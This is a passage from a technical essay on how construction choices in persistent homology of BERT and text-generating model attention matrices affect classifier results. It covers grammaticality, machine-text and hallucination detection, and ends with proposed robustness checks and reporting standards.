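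For H0, the image divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 rows of pixels, so each row covers .02. Many of the heads most important to this classifier send most of their attention to [SEP]. For such a head, by the earlier limit for hubs, the product gives the links to [SEP] an average weight of at most .0115 in an 88-token review, so on average they fall within the last row. In an 11-token sentence, the average can reach .10, so the links can spread over several rows. The software blurs each bar over neighbouring pixels, so the image may faintly preserve some finer differences.

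This can't be the whole explanation, because the minimum rule has the same limit of .0115 and usually works. The minimum and product rules also differ in how bright loops appear in the H1 images. To reduce the influence of late loops, Perez and Reinauer multiply a loop born at .80 or later by five times one minus its birth value. In the bare graph, that is five times the weight of the edge that creates the loop. If attention is spread evenly over 88 tokens, this factor is .057 under the maximum, minimum and mean, but .00065 under the product, so the same loop is 88 times fainter under the product.

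The network's training settings probably matter too. Perez and Reinauer ran a search for each task and each type of complex, but they list only one set of settings per task for all four rules, so a rule with unusual values may have been trained with settings that suited another rule. The learning rate from the CoLA search is eight times the one from the IMDB search, and a rate that is too high can stop a network from learning at all. This seems to have happened elsewhere in the paper, in an experiment that removes high-scoring heads. Three of its CoLA results have a correlation of 0 and an accuracy of 30.9%, as if the network had classified every sentence as ungrammatical.

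A failed run could also explain the single low score for the minimum rule, since four runs near .74 and one at 0 would average .59. The spread across those runs would be far larger than the 0.8 points Perez and Reinauer give for IMDB, though they give that only as a typical figure.

Replacing the product with its square root would distinguish between these explanations. This changes the edge weights but not their order, and the weights return to 1/88 when attention is evenly spread. If accuracy recovered, the scale of the weights would be the cause; otherwise, the product's order of edges would be the more likely cause.

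### Triangles, direction and running time

Adding triangles did not consistently improve the classifier, though the version with triangles often had the highest score. Perez and Reinauer suggest on that basis that the classifier does better with more topological information. With the maximum rule and the CoLA-tuned networks, adding triangles improved the correlation in five of ten comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. With networks tuned on each task, the counts were five, one and four. On IMDB, triangles helped or made no difference with one network and hurt with the other.

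Selecting heads helped more than adding triangles. On CoLA after 4 epochs, a graph without triangles scored .582 using only the 30 highest-scoring heads, while triangles scored .552 with all 144 heads and .561 with the best selection. Both scores with selected heads are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of several head counts on the test set.

The images also limit what the network could learn from higher-dimensional features. In the version with triangles, the images for loops start at a birth value of .50, which excludes any loop made entirely of links stronger than that. The images for cavities cover only death values from .999 to 1. That range makes sense if cavities never fill in, which strengthens the suspicion that Perez and Reinauer added triangles without tetrahedra.

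The directed complex was tested under the least favourable conditions. Perez and Reinauer tried it only on CoLA and used a different library to make its images. They suggest that the images may have been hard for the network to compare because their ranges varied. But in their settings they list a fixed range for the directed images' birth values, from 0 to .01. Loops would almost never appear in such an image, since every edge around them would need a weight of at least .99. Either way, the directed complex's score of .532, against .539 for the undirected graph, is weak evidence about whether direction helps.

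The constructions differ much more clearly in running time than in accuracy. With the bare graph, processing and classifying a sentence took about twice as long as BERT's own prediction. It took up to 20 times as long with triangles and up to 70 times as long with directed edges. Perez and Reinauer identify the conversion of barcodes into images as the bottleneck, because it ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. The ratios therefore depend on this 2022 pipeline as well as on the constructions.

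Kushnareva and colleagues also report that leaving out the H1 bars, which represent loops, and the counts of directed cycles saves a good deal of time and lowers performance only slightly, although they give no figures. In the *Acceptability Judgements* experiments, barcode features took 70% of the computing time, counts at fixed thresholds 24%, and distances to simple attention patterns 6%.

### Different features, similar accuracy

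Those three groups of features come from the 2021 study of machine-written text. Because each group uses a different construction, and the pattern distances use no homology at all, their accuracies provide indirect evidence about how much the construction matters. In percent, they were:

| Features | WebText | Amazon reviews | RealNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold counts | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
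| Barcodes | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Pattern distances | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Word frequencies | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |

The groups differ by at most 2.7 points on each dataset, and their ranking varies between datasets. Threshold counts rank first on WebText and RealNews but last on Amazon reviews. Using all three groups together scores at most 0.8 points higher than using the best single group, which suggests that they largely pick up the same differences between texts. On WebText, the summed length of the H0 bars alone gives 82%.

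Several constructions work well enough for someone who only wants a detector, but these results are less helpful for showing that the topology matters, because the pattern distances did about as well. On CoLA, AlMarri similarly found that four simple statistics per head scored .508 on sentences from new sources, compared with .438 for the H0 features, though the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The statistics included how evenly each token spreads its attention and how much the two weights in a pair differ. AlMarri tried only the mean rule, so we don't know whether another rule would have closed the gap.

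The choice of features extracted from the barcode can affect scores more than the choice of construction rule. *Acceptability Judgements* compared the mean length of the H0 bars with the full set of features, for BERT-type models in three languages. For fine-tuned English BERT, the full set raised the Matthews correlation on CoLA from .635 to .725 on sentences from the same sources as the training data, and from .542 to .565 on sentences from new sources. For an Italian BERT without fine-tuning, the test score rose from .055 to .352. In Perez and Reinauer's experiments, changing the rule never moved a score that much, except for the product on IMDB and one result for the minimum.

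More features did not always help. On the Swedish development set, again without fine-tuning, the mean bar length alone scored .387 and the full feature set scored .243. On the test set, the full feature set did better, scoring .289 against .169.

### Similar accuracy, different shapes

A classifier can perform similarly on two constructions that produce very different barcodes, because it is retrained for each one. Suppose the two tokens of one text give each other weights of .60 and .10, those of another text give each other .40 in both directions, and the length of the H0 bar is one minus the weight kept. Under the maximum rule, the first text has the shorter bar (.40 against .60). Under the minimum rule, the second text has the shorter bar (.60 against .90). A classifier could separate the two texts equally well under either rule, but a researcher who reads the bars directly would reach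 opposite conclusions about which text is more tightly connected.

This affects the explanation that Kushnareva and colleagues give for their strongest feature. Human-written texts had shorter H0 bars, which they interpret as a sign that BERT focuses on sentence structure. The 82% accuracy shows that the sums differ between human and machine texts, but not why. In a head with a strong sink, the same difference could mean that human texts send more attention to [SEP]. The difference might also reverse under the minimum rule.

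Loops are even more sensitive to the construction. Perez and Reinauer grouped the 144 heads by the similarity of their barcodes for three example sentences. With triangles filled in, each sentence had one group, of 49, 86 and 72 heads, in which almost every H1 bar had length zero. The clique complex therefore has practically no loops for between a third and three fifths of the heads. In the bare graph, every head has 45 loops that are never filled in for an 11-token sentence. The two constructions still produced classifiers with correlations of .552 and .539.

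Findings about particular filtration values do not carry over between rules either. Perez and Reinauer report that, for grammatical sentences, H0 bars ending between about .7 and .8 push their classifier toward "ungrammatical". Under the maximum rule, such a bar ends with a link whose larger weight is between .2 and .3. If the smaller weight were .05, the same link would enter between .825 and .875 under the mean rule and at .95 under the minimum rule.

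#### Which heads matter

The ranking of heads appears more stable. Perez and Reinauer ranked the heads under the maximum rule, then used the top ten to train a classifier with the mean rule. The classifier scored .555, compared with .556 when the heads were ranked under the mean rule. For the minimum rule, the corresponding scores were .540 and .547.

A stable ranking doesn't show that the classifier needs these heads. When Perez and Reinauer removed the top ten and trained on the other 134, the classifier scored .533 under the maximum rule and .538 under the minimum, compared with .539 and .548 with all heads. Under the mean rule, the score fell further, from .546 to .484. They conclude that the high-scoring heads are not necessary. We therefore can't infer from the ranking that BERT handles grammar only in those heads.

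*Acceptability Judgements* appears to offer independent support for the roles of particular heads. It tests two methods on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a single grammatical rule. The first method picks the sentence with the shorter mean H0 bar. The second uses representation topology divergence (RTD), which directly compares the two sentences' attention graphs. The same head performed best under both methods for 10 of the 12 grammatical phenomena in BERT and 9 of 12 in the related model RoBERTa.

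The agreement is less surprising than it seems. RTD from sentence a to sentence b measures how long groups of tokens remain separate in a's graph after b's edges would have joined them. In terms of components, this is the H0 sum of a minus the H0 sum of a combined graph that contains the edges of both. RTD in the other direction is the H0 sum of b minus the sum of that same combined graph. Subtracting one from the other removes the combined graph:

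RTD(a, b) − RTD(b, a) = H0 sum of a − H0 sum of b

The second method accepts sentence a if RTD(a, b) is smaller than RTD(b, a), so on this calculation it picks the sentence with the smaller H0 sum. That is also the sentence with the shorter mean bar, because RTD requires each token in one sentence to correspond to a token in the other, which means both have the same number of tokens. The remaining differences may arise because the software computes RTD from the H1 bars of a larger graph, which can include loops. Because the two methods test nearly the same property and both use the maximum rule, their agreement doesn't show that a different construction would lead to the same choice of heads.

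### What carries over to text-generating models

Perez and Reinauer's comparison of rules does not apply directly to models with a causal mask, because only one weight in each pair is nonzero.

The rules may differ unusually little for BERT, even for a model without a mask, because its training favours symmetric attention. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measures the symmetry of the matrix that combines a model's query and key weights. The median score is .77 for BERT-tiny and .62 for BERT-mini, two small versions of BERT, but only .14 and .13 for two sizes of GPT-Neo, a text-generating model. A less symmetric model without a mask could show larger differences between the rules, but this evidence is indirect because the study measures trained weights rather than attention matrices.

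The published tests on text-generating models vary other choices. Merging the prompt into one point greatly improved Bazarova and colleagues' detector, while changing the share of edges that *HalluZig* keeps had little effect on its persistence images. Neither paper tests whether removing the start token would change its result. *HalluZig* also doesn't compare its bare graphs with clique complexes, although filling in triangles would remove many of the loops it counts.

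## Checking whether a finding depends on the construction

A researcher can find out how much a new result depends on the construction by recomputing it under every reasonable alternative. Suppose the candidates are three treatments of the start token (keep it, drop it, or drop it and rescale the rows), three edge scales (1 − w, −ln w and rank), and nine complexes: a graph and a clique complex under each of the four symmetrisation rules, plus the directed flag complex. That makes 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 combinations.

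Most of the 81 combinations are redundant for a text-generating model. Under its causal mask, the maximum, the mean and the directed flag complex give the same sequence of complexes, and the minimum and product leave no edges. That leaves the graph and the clique complex, both with maximum weights, for 18 combinations. Checking a result about H0 takes only nine, because triangles don't affect connected components.

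Leaving out the mean is safe only when the texts have the same number of tokens, n. The mean turns an H0 bar of length d into one of length (1 + d)/2, so the H0 sum becomes half the sum without the mean, plus (n − 1)/2. This added term grows with n and can reverse a comparison between a short text and a long one.

For BERT, which has no mask, all 81 combinations can give different loops. Only 36 can give different H0 bars, because the directed flag complex has the same H0 bars as the maximum rule.

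The grid should contain only constructions that the researcher could defend. For instance, leaving padding tokens in the matrix is a mistake, and adding a construction that does so to the grid would make almost any result look fragile.

### Running the whole grid

Text A has the causally masked four-token attention matrix from earlier, with token 1 as the start token. In text B, token 2 attends to token 1 with weight .75. Token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weights .80 and .19, and token 4 attends to tokens 1, 2 and 3 with weights .70, .06 and .09. Each token's remaining attention goes to itself. We want to know which text is more tightly connected, meaning which has the smaller H0 sum. The sums use unrounded weights, such as 2/3 instead of .67 for text A's link from token 3 to token 2.

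| Start token | Edge value | H0 sum, text A | H0 sum, text B | Tighter text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 1 − w | 1.28 | .75 | B |
| kept | −ln w | 1.71 | .87 | B |
| kept | rank | 6 | 6 | tie |
| dropped | 1 − w | 1.09 | 1.72 | A |
| dropped | −ln w | 1.83 | 4.07 | A |
| dropped | rank | 3 | 3 | tie |
| dropped, rows rescaled | 1 − w | .81 | .75 | B |
| dropped, rows rescaled | −ln w | 1.12 | 1.26 | A |
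| dropped, rows rescaled | rank | 3 | 3 | tie |

Text B wins in three rows, text A wins in three, and three are ties. The tokens of text B connect early through the start token and little of their attention goes to each other, so dropping the start token reverses the result. After rescaling, text B has one very strong link (.95) and one weak one (.30), while text A has .750 and .436. The logarithm penalises the weak link more heavily, so the two scales give different results. The ties after dropping the start token are uninformative, because any three-token text has a rank sum of 3.

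The researcher should fix the grid before seeing the labels, run all of it, and report the median and range as well as the best result. The best result alone is biased upward. If K constructions are equally good, chance still makes their measured scores differ, and the highest one exceeds the true score by about

c · σ · √(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the errors of two constructions, and c is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 18 constructions, c is 1.82. *HalluZig* seems to have used 92 test passages for FAVA, and with that many, a ROC AUC near .73 has a standard error of about .05. With ρ = .75, the best of 18 equally good constructions would score almost .05 too high.

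*HalluZig* contains a small grid of this kind. It covers 12 combinations of the share of edges kept (5% to 30%) and the minimum bar length (5 to 11 layers), with these ROC AUC scores:

| Summary of the barcode | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence image | .715 | .730 | .741 |
| Betti curve | .700 | .727 | .758 |
| Entropy | .574 | .727 | .778 |

The medians are almost equal. A ranking by best score would put entropy first, although entropy also has the lowest score in the grid. *HalluZig* did not exploit this, since its main settings give entropy a score of only .670.

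A researcher can get an unbiased score for a single construction by choosing it on validation texts and testing it once on new ones. Alternatively, they can shuffle the labels many times, rerun the grid each time and record the best score. The best score with the true labels is convincing if it exceeds nearly all of the best scores from the shuffled labels.

Comparing the barcodes themselves across the grid requires a common scale. *Motif-based filtrations for persistent homology* (2026) divides the values in each barcode by the largest filtration value, so that differences reflect structure instead of units. This works well for ranks but is risky for −ln w, because the largest value depends on the single weakest weight in the matrix.

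### Matching texts for length

A result that holds in every cell of the grid may still be due to a difference in the number of tokens, which can shift every cell in the same direction. For TOHA, Bazarova and colleagues divide the length of each spanning forest by the number of response tokens. This removes most of the effect of summing more bars, but the average bar length can still change with the number of tokens. In a causally masked head that attends equally to all visible tokens, the average finite H0 bar is .64 for 4 tokens, .86 for 20 and .96 for 100.

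Percentiles have a similar problem. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* summarises each head by percentiles and describes its features as independent of response length. Every text gets the same number of features, but their values can depend on length. For example, one of the underlying quantities is the attention a token gives to other tokens, which is 1 − 1/i for token i in the head with no preferences, so its median rises as the text gets longer.

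A safer control pairs each text in one class with a text of the same token count in the other. For question answering, both the prompt and the response should match in token count. If there are too few pairs, the researcher can train a classifier on length alone and report its score alongside the other classifiers' scores.

### Shuffling each row

Shuffling tests whether the arrangement of the attention weights matters. It randomly reassigns the weights within each row among the positions that the mask permits. Self-attention weights are best left in place, because moving a large weight off the diagonal would create a strong edge that the head never had. Shuffling then changes only which earlier token gets which weight, and preserves each row's sum, largest weight and entropy, a measure of how evenly the token spreads its attention.

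The masked four-token matrix has 12 such arrangements, because row 2 allows one order, row 3 allows two and row 4 allows six. All 12 have the same H0 bars. The loop from .76 to .79 appears in four of them, including the original, so a random arrangement would produce it one time in three. The barcode therefore gives no evidence of structure beyond the sizes of the weights in each row.

The H0 result is partly a consequence of the mask. Let every token after the first choose the earlier token it attends to most. These n − 1 edges always form a spanning tree, since each one leads further back toward token 1. If R is the total weight of these edges, the maximum spanning tree weighs at least R, so

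sum of the finite H0 bars ≤ (n − 1) − R

The two sides are equal in the example, and whenever a sink at the start takes at least half of every later token's attention. The sum is smaller only if some token has two or more links strong enough to replace another token's best link. Shuffling doesn't change R. A paper that reports H0 sums for a text-generating model should therefore also report R, to show how much the barcode adds beyond the largest weight in each row.

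For real texts, a researcher would draw perhaps 1,000 shuffles per matrix and count how often they give a value as extreme as the real one. Testing every head separately creates another selection problem, because about 51 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would pass a 5% test by chance.

A row shuffle also destroys attention sinks and the bias toward recent tokens, so a head can differ from its shuffled copies merely because it has a sink. A stricter shuffle keeps the sink's column fixed or exchanges weights only between nearby positions. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* used similarly constrained comparisons for a reconstruction of rat cortex. It found far more high-dimensional cliques and cavities there than in random models, including models that kept most of the reconstruction's biological constraints.

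### Comparing with random and geometric matrices

Shuffled copies show what a head would look like if its attention weights were arranged at random, but they don't identify the kind of structure it has. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, addressed this problem for the correlations between 88 neurons in a rat's hippocampus. They ranked the pairs of neurons by correlation to build an order complex. They then measured the area under each curve of Betti numbers and compared it with the areas from 1,000 shuffled matrices and from distances between random points in a cube.

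The Betti curves of the real data were about ten times lower than those of the shuffled matrices and were consistent with those of geometric matrices. Geometric matrices have low Betti curves because, by the triangle inequality, two points close to a third can't be far apart, so triangles fill in loops soon after they appear. Curto and colleagues found that loops in random matrices have widely varying lifetimes, while those in geometric matrices are mostly short-lived. The overall shapes of the curves are stable for matrices with more than about 50 rows, so the method can be used on texts of moderate length.

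A head with few loops could therefore have geometric structure, or it could have a sink, which also fills in loops early. Giusti and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity, because some neurons correlate more strongly with the whole population than others. They generated random matrices that preserved each neuron's total correlation on average. These matrices behaved like ordinary random matrices, so the differences between neurons did not explain the result. For attention, the researcher can repeat the comparison with the sink removed.

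Long bars are also weak evidence on their own, because random graphs can produce them. Kahle's *Topology of random clique complexes* (2007) studies graphs in which each pair of n vertices has an edge with probability p. For large n, the clique complex almost always has loops if p is well above 1/n and well below 1/√n, and almost never has them if p is well below 1/n or well above 1/∛n. For 128 tokens, these three values are about 0.8%, 9% and 20% of all pairs. *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022) puts the point where loops vanish at roughly 1/√n and proves that some loops last for nearly the whole interval in which loops exist. These results describe the limit of large n, so simulation is better for a single text.

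For a causal head, the simulation should pass random scores through the mask and the softmax rather than use a random symmetric matrix. This comparison is fairer because the mask gives early tokens larger weights even if the scores are random.

### Testing against simpler features

A barcode may pass all these tests and still be no more useful than a simpler function of the same matrix. Bazarova and colleagues made this comparison for hallucination detection. They trained classifiers on one kind of feature at a time, taken from all heads, and measured ROC AUC:

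| Features | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard topological features | .67 | .69 | .69 | .70 |
| Sparsity | .66 | .70 | .49 | .61 |
| Entropy | .75 | .77 | .38 | .68 |
| Spectral norm | .73 | .72 | .49 | .64 |
| Attention to the first token | .65 | .61 | .62 | .64 |
| Distance between prompt and response barcodes | .77 | .73 | .73 | .60 |
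| TOHA score (merged prompt) | .86 | .98 | .75 | .96 |

TOHA scores best in every column, by a wide margin on CoQA. But the standard topological features, such as the sum of the bar lengths, do worse than entropy on Mistral and better on Llama-2, so topology in general does not explain TOHA's lead. Separating the prompt from the response probably matters more. The table gives no error ranges, and one trained classifier scores .38, which suggests that some of these results are unreliable.

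A fairer baseline would also separate the prompt from the response. Bazarova and colleagues tested one such baseline, the ratio between attention to the prompt and attention to the response so far, using the same procedure for choosing heads. On Llama-2-7B, the ratio scored .76 on CoQA and .59 on XSum, a summarisation dataset, while TOHA scored .90 and .68. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio scored .71 and .58, while TOHA scored .79 and .69.

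The comparison leaves out the largest weight in each row. As in the spanning-tree argument, linking each of the r response tokens to the earlier token it attends to most gives a forest attached to the prompt. The TOHA score before division is therefore at most r minus the sum of these largest weights. In the four-token example with two response tokens, the score and this bound both equal .88. For a one-word answer that is a single token, the two are always equal. Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA still beats chance on one-word answers, so the largest weight alone carries some information. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would do as well as TOHA on longer answers.

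*HalluZig* compares its method with Laplacian eigenvalues, which come from a matrix that combines a graph's edge weights with each token's total attention. If this matrix is built from causally masked attention without symmetrising, it is triangular, and its eigenvalues are just its diagonal entries. They then amount to one number per token, such as the attention it receives from other tokens. The ROC AUC scores on Llama-3.1-8B were:

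| Features | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalues | .748 | .589 |
| Persistence images, best run | .730 | .733 |
| Persistence images, mean of five runs | .683 | .659 |

The eigenvalue method does better on NQ-Open and worse on TruthfulQA. *HalluZig* warns that its labels may have affected the comparison. GPT-4o-mini assigned the three labels to 711, 91 and 15 of the 817 TruthfulQA answers, compared with about 500, 250 and 80 in the study that introduced the eigenvalue method. *HalluZig* also generated answers at a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness. With a fifth of the data held out for testing, only about 18 test answers would have the second label, so the standard error is at least .05.

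The eigenvalues' low score on TruthfulQA is also unusual. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* reports .805 and .783 for them at two temperatures, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model and labels from GPT-4. Its own features, which use no homology, are attention entropy and three percentiles of how much attention pairs of tokens give to others. They beat the eigenvalues in 15 of 16 comparisons and scored .853 and .807 on TruthfulQA. These scores can't be compared directly with those in *HalluZig* because the labels differ, but the four numbers per head are a baseline for future work that takes little compute.

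The best way to test whether the barcode adds value is to train one classifier on simple features and another on those features plus the barcode, then compare them on the same new texts. The researcher can also recompute the barcodes from row-shuffled matrices and retrain. If accuracy doesn't fall, the classifier was not using the arrangement of the weights.

### Claims about detectors and claims about shape

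The number of these checks a paper needs depends on what it claims. A detector can use an arbitrary construction. If the researcher chose the construction without using the test labels, and the detector performs well on new texts of matched length, that result holds even if every other construction fails.

A claim about the shape of a model's attention needs more support. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) points out that how long a feature persists always depends on the chosen filtration. The statement that text B is more tightly connected than text A held in only three of nine cells, so it reflects the construction as much as the texts. The narrower statement that text B's tokens join through stronger links when the start token is kept can still hold. Similarly, a claim that hallucinated answers contain more loops should hold with and without the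 sink and with triangles filled in, or else be limited to a specific construction.

A claim that topology itself is useful requires different evidence, namely that the barcode adds information beyond simple features of the same matrix and that this advantage disappears when the rows are shuffled.

### What a paper should report

To let others rebuild its complex, a paper should state:

- the model, layers and heads, whether there is a causal mask, and whether it averages heads
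- what a point is: a token, a merged group of tokens, or a whole head, as in the work of Mason and Anand
- how it treats padding, special tokens, the start token and the prompt, and whether it rescales the rows afterwards
- the length limit, and whether it cuts the text or the matrix
- the rule for combining two-way weights, and which half of the matrix the software reads
- the formula for edge values, or the exact threshold or percentage and what the percentage refers to
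- whether it fills in triangles, up to which dimension, and whether edges have a direction
- when points enter, how it treats bars that never end, and which bars it discards
- the software version and the features it computes from the barcode
- every construction it tried, with the results, and how it chose the main one
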